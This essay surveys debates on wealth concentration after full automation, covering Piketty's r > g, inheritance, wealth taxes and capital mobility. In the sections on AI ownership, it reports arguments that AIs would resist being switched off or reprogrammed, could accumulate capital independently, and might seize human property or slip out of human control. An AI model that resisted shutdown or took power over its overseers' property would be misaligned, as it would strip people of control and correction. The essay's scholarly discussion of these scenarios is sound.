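The *Kelly rule* gives the amount of risk that maximizes the long-run growth of an investor's wealth. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone saves equally, the people who invest roughly by this rule eventually own almost everything, while cautious investors slowly fall behind and reckless ones go broke.

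### How automation raises returns at the top

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models the link between automation and fortunes. Households in the model save, but each year a household has probability p of losing all its wealth and starting again with only its wage. These *dissipation shocks* represent the ways a fortune can be lost, such as when an owner dies and leaves nothing to their children.

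Because some fortunes are always vanishing, the surviving ones have to keep growing to maintain the total. If automation raises the demand for capital, the survivors have to grow faster, and they do so only if the return is higher. In textbook models, which treat the whole population as one family, saving instead rises until r is back where it was. Moll and colleagues find that the return settles at

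$$r = \rho + p\,\gamma\,\alpha$$

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, γ is their preference for steady consumption, as in Piketty's example, and α is the net capital share. A household that avoids a shock sees its wealth grow at pα a year. Dividing by p gives the measure of inequality that Jones calls η, so in this model η equals the net capital share. If everyone earns the same wage, the top 1 percent's share of income is 100^(α − 1).

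| Net capital share (α) | Income share of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 95% | 79% |

Concentration therefore increases with α and approaches 100 percent as labor's share disappears. Moll and colleagues don't take the formula that far. Without wages, a household that lost its wealth would have nothing to start again with.

At today's capital share, the simple model produces far too little inequality, with an η of about 0.2 compared with roughly 0.7 in the data. In an extended version, only 6.6 percent of households can own risky business capital, and the rest hold safe bonds. This raises η to about 0.66 because some investors have a long run of good luck. Inequality in this version depends on the return on investors' wealth minus ρ and γg, which equals Piketty's r − g in the special case where investors reinvest everything.

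They estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, and that this broader gap has widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Safe interest rates fell by about 3 points between 1960 and 2020, while three measures of the return on American business capital rose by 1 to 2 points from 1970 to 2020. Falling interest rates therefore don't show that returns at the top have fallen, and they benefit investors who borrow to buy business capital.

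Moll and colleagues simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980. In their model, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle, and η for income rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the rise that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimate.

This calculation assumes that automation caused the whole decline in labor's share, which is far from established. In the model, higher markups or lower taxes on capital raise inequality at the top in the same way. The three quarters is better read as the effect of a falling labor share, whatever the cause.

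The model separates two often-confused effects of a rising capital share, which gives more income to those who already own capital and also makes ownership more concentrated. In 1980 the top 1 percent of earners received about 15 percent of capital income and 8 percent of labor income, so one extra percentage point of capital share raised their share of all income by only 0.07 percentage points. Their share doubled from 10 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2012, so nearly all of the increase must have come from changes in who owns capital or in pay at the top.

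### Heirs, trusts and foundations

Most people in rich countries acquire wealth by saving out of wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes how this saving passes capital between generations. The young save some of their wages for retirement, and the machines their savings pay for raise the next generation's wages. Without wages, the young own only what their parents give them. A child's place in the wealth distribution then depends on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they pass on, while education and talent matter little.

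If people live much longer but have children at the same age, heirs will inherit late in life and be far richer in their last decades than before. Trammell and Patel expect many parents to respond by giving their children wealth earlier.

Today the child of a bankrupt heir can still earn a high income, for example as a surgeon. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy, neither a person who squanders a fortune nor their descendants could ever regain the family's relative wealth. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealthy families to make more use of trusts that limit how quickly heirs can spend.

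Trusts would matter because saving habits change between generations. In the earlier example, suppose that families switch between thrift and spending once every 30 years on average. The share of wealth held by those who are thrifty at any given time then levels off at 69 percent. If trusts lengthened the average time between switches to 100 years, that share would level off at 86 percent.

Philanthropy won't necessarily disperse wealth. American foundations must generally pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year. With a return of 20 percent, a foundation that pays out the minimum still grows by 15 percent, as fast as the whole economy in the example's first year. Trammell and Patel predict that foundations and charitable trusts will collect a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. A permanent endowment accumulates wealth like any other owner who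 saves heavily, but gifts reduce concentration if they go to many poor people or to a charity that spends the money soon.

### Poor countries without a labor advantage

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have plenty of workers and little capital, so a new machine adds a lot to output, and they can import existing technology. Trammell and Patel cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2021 that the growth advantage from abundant labor disappears when capital can easily replace workers. A robot that needs no workers is no more productive in a country with millions of underemployed people than in one without them.

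Suppose people in a poor country own a tenth as much capital per person as people in a rich one. If both earn 20 percent on their capital and reinvest three quarters of it, their capital grows by 15 percent a year. The poor country becomes vastly richer but still has a tenth as much capital per person. If its return were lower than the rich country's, better technology or government could raise it to the same level, which would stop the relative gap from widening but wouldn't close it.

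Foreigners could still build robot factories in poor countries, but they would keep the profits. Oil and minerals offer some protection, as with the data centers American firms are building in the Gulf states. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Even rich countries could fall behind if they have to import AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that pays a foreign company to use its AI. The annual fee is about an eighth of output. As foreigners reinvest, their share of the country's capital rises toward 70 percent. If the fee grows to a quarter of output or more as automation spreads, foreigners end up owning nearly all of the country's capital.

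The drift depends on the assumed size of the fee. If several companies offered similar AI, competition would push the fee toward the cost of running the machines, and much less income would leave. Wossnig presents the results as conditional comparisons, not forecasts.

### Does the spiral appear in a simulated economy?

Wossnig also simulates the distribution of wealth among households as machines take over more of the work. In the simulation, investment returns vary across households with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, in line with household data. A household's advantage in returns shrinks by half in about eight years. People die, and newcomers with little wealth replace them.

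Without new taxes, the simulated wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, with the top 1 percent holding 24 percent of wealth and the top 10 percent holding 53 percent. Inequality is high but does not grow indefinitely, and the Gini is lower than the 0.75 that Trammell and Patel report for the United States today.

The result doesn't refute Trammell and Patel, because people in the simulation still earn wages. Its tasks complement one another, so output can't grow without limit through capital alone. Wage earners keep buying shares, and Wossnig credits their saving with preventing wealth from concentrating in a few hands. Full automation would remove most of that saving. The simulation is therefore better evidence about a long transition, in which ordinary people can still buy capital with their savings, than about the economy Trammell and Patel describe.

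### What could slow the divergence?

The rich would lose ground if they spent more, but few people attempt to spend on the scale required. With a 20 percent return, an owner of $10 billion earns $2 billion a year. To save no larger a share of income than the spenders in the earlier example, that owner would have to spend $800 million in the first year and 12 percent more each year after that. Large families also divide fortunes. Alexander imagines artificial wombs and robot nannies that would let a rich person raise thousands of children, but he doubts this would change much, because other rich people would keep their fortunes whole.

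Cheap index funds counter both luck and unequal returns, since everyone who holds the same fund earns the same return. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, model households that differ in how well they can invest. They suggest that low-cost passive funds and wider stock ownership narrow these differences, while private equity, private credit, venture capital and unsuccessful trading by small investors may widen them.

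However, an index fund can only hold companies that sell shares to the public. In the debate that Patel hosted, he and Imas worried about which companies a public fund should buy. Such a fund might own today's leading AI company and miss an unknown robotics firm that later takes the whole market. Small savers can get some indirect access to private firms through public companies, such as Microsoft with its stake in OpenAI, or through banks that lend out their deposits. But depositors earn a low, safe return, and the firms' owners keep the rest.

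Pooled funds would not equalize saving rates. Even if a fund gave small savers the same return as billionaires, a family that reinvested 60 percent of its return would still fall behind one that reinvested 90 percent. The quarter of Americans with no wealth would have nothing to put into the fund.

Taxes can reverse the widening gap between fortunes. Alexander thinks voters would be fairly likely to tax capital heavily enough to push r below g, and that this would eventually bring equality. In an economy where all growth comes from capital, the tax can push r below g only if the government or the people who receive the money reinvest part of it. If they spend it all, the tax lowers g along with the growth of private fortunes.

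Wars and depressions broke up many of the great fortunes of 1914, and Trammell and Patel expect such shocks to become rarer if AI makes the world more stable. Shocks also reduce inequality only if the rich lose a larger share of their wealth than others do. A war that destroyed half of every owner's machines would leave their shares of wealth unchanged, and at 15 percent growth the economy would recover in about five years.

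## Would today's owners still own the capital?

In the examples so far, every fortune belongs to a person, a family or a foundation, and the law protects it however large it grows. *Capital in the 22nd Century* relies on both conditions when it forecasts that the richest and most patient families will end up with nearly everything. Several critics accept the paper's economics but dispute its assumptions about ownership.

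### The unstated premises

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), breaks the forecast into eight premises. Trammell and Patel state four of them: AI and robots can replace all labor, returns on capital stay high, the world becomes stable enough for families to pass on their wealth, and governments do little to redistribute it. Mowshowitz adds four that he thinks they leave implicit: people survive and thrive, people remain the main owners of capital, people keep making sensible investment decisions although AIs are far more intelligent, and private property holds indefinitely at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.

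If all eight are true, he agrees that inequality grows without limit. But he finds the combination implausible, and he thinks the distribution of wealth among people would be a minor concern in such a world.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar complaint about economists in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). If an analysis assumes the likelier answer to each of ten open questions, and each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the whole analysis has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding. In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit put the odds that Trammell's assumptions hold at roughly one in a hundred.

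Multiplying the odds exaggerates the problem because it treats the questions as independent. People's survival, control of their investments and legal rights all depend on whether AIs do what people want. If the ten questions were equivalent to two independent ones, the analysis would have a 36 percent chance of holding.

Trammell and Patel present their argument as conditional. They write that they want to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model in a world of capital-driven growth, and doubts about property law don't affect such an argument. But when Patel introduced *Capital in the 22nd Century* to readers, he predicted that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's AI investors controlling all the galaxies. This prediction is justified only if the premises are likely to be true.

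### What happened to the landowners

Kulveit thinks people's share of capital is more likely to fall to roughly zero. He relies on Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which assumes that there is peace and that humans own everything at the start. Millidge compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and industry needed enormous investment, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in many countries that had no revolution.

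During the Industrial Revolution, factories, canals and railways earned higher returns than land, and newcomers with small initial stakes built many of these businesses. Spreading their money across the whole economy would not have given landowners most of the growth, because it came from firms that didn't yet exist. Landowners understood farming but didn't know what a factory would earn, so they couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site. Millidge expects AIs to gain wealth as these newcomers did, by understanding new industries better than their investors do, keeping part of the profit and reinvesting it.

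He writes that the original owners' share would shrink geometrically even if only 1 percent of new value leaked to newcomers in each round of growth. This is correct, but how fast the share shrinks depends on the size of the leak. The table assumes that capital grows by 15 percent a year, as in the previous section, and that AIs keep a fixed part of the growth on people's capital and reinvest as much as people do.

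| Part of the growth that AIs keep | People's share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 93% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.06% |

Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today. If AIs kept half of new value, people would lose half of their remaining share about every nine years. If AIs kept 1 percent, the first halving would take more than 450 years.

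In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay Alexander was answering, Rudolf Laine gives a reason to expect little wealth to leak from today's owners. Talent has always been hard to buy. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it. Once an AI can do the work of a star engineer, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy. Industrialists kept much of what they produced because few people had their skills, but an AI that competes with copies of itself would have much less bargaining power.

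A common reply to Laine is that value moves to whatever is scarce next, which might be chip factories, electricity or rare minerals if talent becomes cheap. But most of these are capital too, and the rest are natural resources, so the income would still go to their owners. Capital as a whole could earn nearly all income while many of today's owners hold kinds that earn little, such as the house in Kansas City.

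### Can an AI own anything?

Value can pass to AIs only if they can keep what they earn, which present law doesn't allow. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that an AI system is the property of the company that made it, so its earnings go to the company and its shareholders. By contrast, nobody owned the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy. A reader of Millidge's essay argued that if AIs faithfully served their owners, people would keep most of the capital, just as aristocrats would have if a matching share of industrialists had worked only to enrich them.

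Millidge wants to keep AIs from becoming independent owners. He would ban AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight, and he sees little commercial reason to build them. One reader disputed the commercial point, arguing that an AI that can pursue long-term goals is worth more to a company, as an employee with that ability is.

Salib and Goldstein want the opposite change in the law, to keep humans safe. A company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, so the AI has a strong incentive to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. A promise not to switch AIs off wouldn't help much, since people couldn't credibly commit to it. If AIs had the right to own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and the prospect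 of future trade would give both more to gain from peace than from disabling the other.

A reader of the LessWrong summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people can still produce something worth buying. Even if AIs were better at every task, people might keep a *comparative advantage*, meaning that AIs would pay them for some work and spend the time saved on something more valuable. Kulveit objects that this depends on AI time being scarce. A busy surgeon hires a typist because she can't be in two places at once, but an AI can run another copy of itself, so it would pay a typist no more than the copy costs.

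Property rights for AIs would also blur the distinction between capital and labor. If AIs owned themselves, their pay would count as wages, and labor's share of income could be high while people earned almost no wages. The same competition between copies would push the AIs' pay down toward the rent on the chips they run on. Most of the income would then go to the chips' owners, who would at first be people.

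Differences in saving could change who owns the capital over time. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all capital, and all capital earns 20 percent a year. If people reinvest three quarters of their return and AIs reinvest all of theirs, the AIs would own half of all capital after about 92 years, even if they took nothing from anybody.

People could also lose the benefit of capital that legally belongs to a human institution. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts, but not AIs, to accumulate capital. The two kinds of owner could be hard to tell apart. Trammell and Patel note that it may be easier to get AIs than people to commit to a policy. If a foundation had AI trustees, a fixed mission and instructions to reinvest, no person would receive its income or be able to redirect it.

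### Would AIs respect human property?

All of this assumes that the law still works. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks it wouldn't. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that depend on someone's power to enforce them, and he expects AIs to take that power. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. If there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property but not people's. Lermen adds that even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

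In Stratechery, Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to human control and the property laws of 2025. He thinks an AI beyond human control is more realistic. If abundance did arrive under human control, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, makes the most detailed argument that people would keep their property. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He assumes that people do no useful work and live entirely off their investments. The other 49 American states could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and he thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next. He argues that AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

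Assadi's historical evidence comes from Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and seized grain, and industrial output fell by about 80 percent. The example is weak because Russia was also fighting a civil war and the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were running farms and factories. Land reform is a closer comparison. Around 1950, the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan transferred much of the rented farmland from landlords to tenants at low prices, and their economies then grew quickly. Taking property from a clearly defined group that lives on rents doesn't necessarily frighten everyone else.

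Daniel Filan raised a similar objection in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. He suggested that productive AIs could adopt a rule that cuts out only the owners who contribute nothing, which would not threaten the AIs themselves. Assadi answered that today's best AIs will one day be obsolete and in the same position as people, so they have reason to oppose the rule. His answer holds only if AI progress continues and old models remain separate owners that can't upgrade themselves. Filan thought upgrading would be much easier for AIs than for people.

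Assadi names cases where his argument fails. A single AI that surpassed everyone else would not need a property system, and AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly could take human property without endangering their own. He considers the British colonization of Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything made sense for the conqueror, because a far more powerful society suddenly met one that had no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AIs to join existing companies and markets gradually, which would make people and AIs partners in many separate organizations instead of two opposing camps. His argument is therefore much stronger for a slow transition than for a fast one.

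A commenter on Lermen's essay, apparently Scott Alexander, described another way property could survive. AIs might follow their companies' written rules, which include obeying the law. The economy after the transition would then grow out of the present one, and money would keep its value. Another commenter replied that executives and officials, not shareholders, write those rules and so would decide which property rights to honor. The scenario the first commenter cites partly supports this objection, since its billionaires become trillionaires but still rank below the small group that controls the AIs.

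### Power after labor loses its value

Governments may have less reason to protect ordinary people's property if they no longer need those people's work. Laine argues that industrial states invested in education and allowed freedom partly because skilled, prosperous citizens made them stronger. Workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. Once AI runs the economy and the army, a state that spends less on its people and more on its machines gains an advantage over its rivals. He sees existing democracies as the best protection, but notes that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

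His best case is a much richer and more unequal Norway, with income from AI replacing oil. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so it is evidence that established institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its workers. It provides little evidence about whether people could gain political power after losing their economic power.

Trammell and Patel reply to this worry that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being necessary for production. AI might let many people build biological weapons, for example, and a society with imagination could find some safer way to keep power widely shared. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became sedentary, people started going to the gym.

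Kulveit answered in a comment on their essay that biological weapons threaten people, not data centers, so threats to use them become less effective as machines take over the work of government. If such threats did work, large free populations would become a danger that a government would want to reduce. He also expects AI policing to detect dissent before it spreads.

His first point matters less if the owners are still people, as Trammell and Patel assume, because a virus could kill them too. The second is harder to answer. The ability to destroy is also a poor substitute for a vote, because it gives the most influence to whoever is most willing to use it. Trammell and Patel don't describe an arrangement that would avoid this.

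Elections might not be enough either. Kulveit compares people among far more capable AIs to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what they want just by persuading them. Voters could keep every formal right while AIs shaped what they voted for. Millidge is more hopeful about the near term. He expects people to keep political power longer than economic power, and welfare states to distribute part of a very large surplus.

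### Piketty's arithmetic with AI owners

A reader of Kulveit's essay asked which economic conclusions fail once AIs can own and consume things, since forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking human labor share seem unaffected. The forecast that capital will concentrate is also unaffected, because the owners in the formula for g can be AIs or families, and wealth still moves toward whoever reinvests the most at the highest return. The wealth of an AI that consumes nothing would grow faster than that of even the thriftiest heirs.

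As with thrifty families, the gap between r and g is a poor guide here. In the example where AIs start with 1 percent of capital, the gap shrinks from about 5 percentage points to zero while people's share of capital falls toward zero.

Confiscation changes who owns capital at once, regardless of r and g, so the r > g arithmetic doesn't cover it. It resembles the wars and nationalizations after 1914, and Lermen expects AI to bring the largest such shock yet.

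If AIs owned capital, inequality would also be harder to measure, because the Gini coefficient depends on who counts as a separate owner. Kulveit points out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. If a million copies each held a millionth of all capital, the Gini coefficient among them would be zero, even though they would all use it for the same goal.

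## Would Piketty's tax on capital work in an automated economy?

Piketty proposes an annual tax on wealth, ideally worldwide, with rates that rise with the size of the fortune. Such a tax can limit the largest fortunes only if people still own the capital and governments can still collect from them. The latest version of his proposal is part of the *Global Justice Report*, which the World Inequality Lab, his research group in Paris, launched in June 2026.

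### Paying the tax in shares

*How to Get There*, the Global Justice Project's chapter on financing by Piketty and his coauthors, gives the rates. An adult with less than about €1.1 million, ten times the world's average wealth, would pay nothing. Anyone with more than about €550 million would pay 20 percent of their whole fortune every year.

Few fortunes earn 20 percent a year, so the owners would have to sell assets to less wealthy people or hand over shares to a new World Sovereign Fund, which would own about 10 percent of the world's capital by 2035. The fund's investment income would gradually replace the tax. Billionaires would pay only about a sixth of the wealth tax collected in the first decade, partly because their fortunes would shrink so fast. By 2100, the richest 0.001 percent of people would hold 0.05 percent of personal wealth, down from 6.4 percent. The closest precedents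 are the one-time taxes after the world wars, which had top rates of 50 percent in Germany and 90 percent in Japan.

The plan assumes an economy very different from Trammell and Patel's. It projects that capital's net share of income will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 24 percent in 2100, and the net return on capital from 5.4 to 3.4 percent. It relies mainly on national policies such as minimum wages and limits on pay gaps to reduce income inequality, and those would achieve little in a country where hardly anyone earned a wage. According to RTL's *25h de travail par semaine et 3 mois de congés* (2026), Piketty imagines people in 2100 working 25 hours a week with three months of vacation.

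The same tax rates would have very different effects if capital earned much more. The table shows how fast a fortune would grow if its owner reinvested everything left after tax.

| Wealth per adult | Tax rate | Growth if r is 5% | Growth if r is 20% | Growth if r is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €11 million | 5% | 0% | 15% | 35% |
| €55 million | 10% | −5% | 10% | 30% |
| €110 million | 15% | −10% | 5% | 25% |
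| €550 million or more | 20% | −15% | 0% | 20% |

If capital returned 5 percent, close to today's rate, the tax would halve the largest fortunes in a little over four years. At a 20 percent return, the fortunes would stay the same size while the economy in the earlier examples grew by 15 percent a year, so they would shrink relative to the economy almost as quickly. At 40 percent, the return in Korinek and Suh's simulation, they would grow by 20 percent a year in an economy growing by 18 percent, and wealth would keep concentrating. Tax rates would therefore have to rise with the return on capital.

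Piketty's comments on AI have mostly been about who directs the investment. In Ara's *Thomas Piketty* (2026), an interview, he criticizes a future in which a few billionaires build data centers around the world and use ever more energy and minerals. He suggests that a sovereign fund could start with the same shares and later put less money into data centers and more into solar panels and transport. He thinks billionaires who say they lack the cash to pay a wealth tax are really concerned about losing control of their companies.

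### California's vote

In the same interview, Piketty said that a wealth tax could win in California, where polls showed 60 to 65 percent support. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. In November 2026, 52 percent of voters rejected it. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless voters reverse the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

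Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* that opponents of the tax outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed it, and critics warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. Mowshowitz thinks the technology industry is usually bluffing when it threatens to leave California, but he wrote on his blog, thezvi, that this tax would drive it out. The same month, Washington State's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million.

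The vote is weak evidence about a worldwide tax, because much of the case against the proposal was that billionaires would leave. But it does suggest that voters are more willing to tax high incomes than assets.

### What the tax would cost in growth

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel call a global, highly progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. They also expect redistribution to be easier to justify than it is today, because governments wouldn't need to reward hard work or entrepreneurship, and people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than pay.

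But they concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today. In Solow's growth model, if capital's share is 35 percent, cutting the saving rate by a quarter eventually lowers output by about 14 percent. After that the economy grows as fast as before, because its long-run growth comes from technology. If growth comes from accumulating capital instead, less saving slows it permanently. If r is 20 percent and people reinvest three quarters of it, the economy grows by 15 percent a year. If they save a quarter less, it grows by 11.25 percent a year, and after 50 years it is less than a sixth of the size it would have been.

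Paying the tax in shares would reduce the loss of investment, because a sovereign fund could hold the shares and reinvest the income in more machines. The original owners may still save less if they expect the tax to take much of what they save.

People without capital would have to choose between a larger share of output now and a larger economy later. Suppose the government divides the revenue equally, everyone spends their payment, and owners reinvest three quarters of what they earn after tax. A 10 percent wealth tax pays out five times as much as a 2 percent tax in the first year. But the economy grows by 7.5 percent a year under the higher tax and 13.5 percent under the lower one, so after 27 years the lower tax pays more.

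### Inheritances and minimum spending

Trammell and Patel think the cost would be smaller if governments taxed large inheritances and subsidized small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they had expected to live long enough to use. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. Piketty has proposed a similar grant, worth 60 percent of average wealth, for everyone at age 25.

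An inheritance tax comes only once a generation, so its rate would have to be very high. In the earlier example, thrifty owners' wealth grows by 18 percent a year and spenders' by 12 percent. Over 30 years, the ratio of a thrifty fortune to a spender's grows sixfold, and the tax would have to take about 83 percent of the thrifty fortune to restore the original ratio. If longer lives put 60 years between inheritances, it would have to take 97 percent. Mowshowitz expects the very rich in such a world not to die at all, and thinks a tax at death large enough to matter would badly distort people's behavior.

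Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending, like the one American law imposes on foundations, to stop patient families' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. In the same example, requiring everyone to spend at least 8 percent of their wealth each year would hold the thrifty to the spenders' growth rate. The distribution of wealth would stop changing, but after 50 years the economy would be less than a tenth of the size it would have reached without the rule.

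Spending would be hard to define, because an owner could call research an expense and go on investing. Mowshowitz also objects that people would consume enormous resources just to satisfy the rule. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the rule amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit, and consider simplicity its main advantage. They add that governments might need a maximum spending rate too, to stop poorer people from permanently running down the assets they and their heirs live on.

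### Can capital leave?

A tax on capital gives investors a reason to build in other countries. If an investor has $100 million of machines in each of two countries and one country raises its tax, the investor can put all the earnings into the other. If the machines earn 5 percent a year, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxing country after about eight years. If they earn 100 percent, it takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel give rougher figures of a decade and a year.

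Depreciation speeds this up. AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, so an owner who replaces them abroad can reach the same two-to-one ratio in one year, even with a return of 5 percent. Some AI capital is therefore already nearly as mobile as Trammell and Patel expect all capital to become.

Trammell and Patel give two other reasons to expect capital to move more easily. First, robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and some could operate in international waters or in space. Second, tax havens might become harder to pressure. Today's havens are too small to resist. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American clients, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Their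 main hope is that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their promises.

The argument that capital will move abroad works best against taxes collected where capital operates, such as a tax on a factory's profits. Piketty wants to tax people on everything they own, so moving a factory abroad wouldn't reduce its owner's bill. In the Ara interview, he proposes that emigrants keep paying in proportion to the years they lived in the country. Someone who left France at 60 would owe 60/61 of the French tax a year later. He thinks countries can start without a global register of assets.

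That would make leaving a poor way to avoid the tax for decades, but the share owed would fall over time. A person who emigrated at 30 would owe half the tax at 60, and children born abroad would owe nothing. Piketty would seize the assets of people who refuse to pay, but this is harder once most of their capital is in another country.

### Albrecht's objection

Even if every country adopted the same tax, savers could avoid it by saving less. In Economic Forces, Albrecht argues that the workers the tax is meant to help would then end up paying it.

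Suppose savers want to earn 5 percent after tax and would rather spend their money than accept less. If the government takes half of the return, nobody will buy a machine that earns less than 10 percent before tax. As old machines wear out, owners replace only those that can earn 10 percent. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less, while the remaining savers still get their 5 percent.

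Albrecht adds that workers lose more when capital substitutes easily for labor. The standard model supports only part of this. If a tax raises the rent R by a small percentage, wages and capital change by

$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} = -\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\frac{\Delta R}{R}, \qquad \frac{\Delta K}{K} = -\frac{\sigma}{s_L}\,\frac{\Delta R}{R}$$

where s_K and s_L are the shares of capital and labor in income. A higher σ makes the capital stock shrink more, but it doesn't directly change the effect on the wage. The table shows the long-run effect of a 30 percent tax on the return after depreciation, in an economy where capital is worth three years' output, depreciates by 5 percent a year and earns 35 percent of income.

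| σ | Capital | Output | Wage | Tax revenue, as a share of original output | Workers' income if they receive all the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −6% | −12% | 7.2% | −1.0% |
| 1 | −29% | −11% | −11% | 6.1% | −1.7% |
| 2 | −47% | −18% | −10% | 4.5% | −2.6% |

With a higher σ, capital and output fall much further, but the wage falls slightly less. Workers still do worse overall because the tax raises less money from a smaller capital stock. Even if they received all the revenue, they would end up slightly poorer than with no tax. An economy with a high σ may also start with a larger capital share, which makes wages more sensitive to the rent on capital. If capital earned 63 percent of income and σ were 2, the same rise in rent would cut the wage by 25 percent.

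These are long-run results. At first, owners pay the whole tax because the machines already exist, and buildings can take decades to wear out. The argument also applies only to the *normal return*, the return savers need before they will invest. A tax on a company's monopoly profits, if the government could identify them, wouldn't discourage investment.

After full automation, if machines are perfect substitutes for people, a tax that halved the number of machines wouldn't lower the wage. People without capital would keep their pay, however small, and receive a payment on top. Only a very high tax would stop accumulation. If capital earned 20 percent and savers wanted at least 5 percent, the government could take up to three quarters of the return before they stopped adding capital.

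Albrecht says a capital tax would not help workers even then, but that is true only if they receive none of the revenue. His objection is strongest during the transition, which he expects to be long, and Trammell and Patel's proposal makes the most sense after it. A government would have trouble knowing when to switch to their proposal, since labor's share of income can fall sharply and then recover before automation is complete.

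### Taxes during the transition

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, look for taxes that would leave all workers better off during the transition. In their model, pay rises faster than output for engineers and others who build AI, rises in line with output for doctors and teachers, and falls for workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff. The government therefore taxes the workers who build AI and gives the money to the replaceable workers.

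The best tax rate depends on the goal. If the government only wants to keep the replaceable workers at their old standard of living, the rate rises at first and later falls, because a richer economy can compensate them with a smaller part of its income. If it wants them to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising. If one company controls AI, its profits are too small to cover the compensation early on but large enough later.

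The model has no capital and assumes that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, so it understates the cost of redistribution. It also stops applying once machines can build AI themselves.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate how much a government could raise from wages as labor's share of income shrinks. If ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

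$$\frac{s_L}{1+\varepsilon\, s_L}$$

With ε = 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 49 percent of output when labor's share is 65 percent, and 10 percent when labor's share is 10 percent. American taxes now raise about 25 percent of output. If labor's share fell below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much.

### Taxing consumption instead

Trammell and Patel first wrote that taxing consumption would slow growth much as taxing capital does. The economist Tom Holden argued that a consumption tax is better because it doesn't penalize saving. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land after labor income disappears.

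Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 20 percent on it. With a 100 percent consumption tax, which doubles every price, the $100 buys $50 worth of goods today or $60 worth next year, so waiting still brings 20 percent more. If the government instead takes half of the return on capital, the $100 buys $100 worth today or $110 worth next year, so waiting brings only 10 percent more.

Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on all wages and existing wealth. In the example above, the tax takes half of both. In an economy without wages, it amounts to a one-time levy on existing wealth. If the government pays the revenue out equally, it can bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it likes by setting the tax high enough, without discouraging saving.

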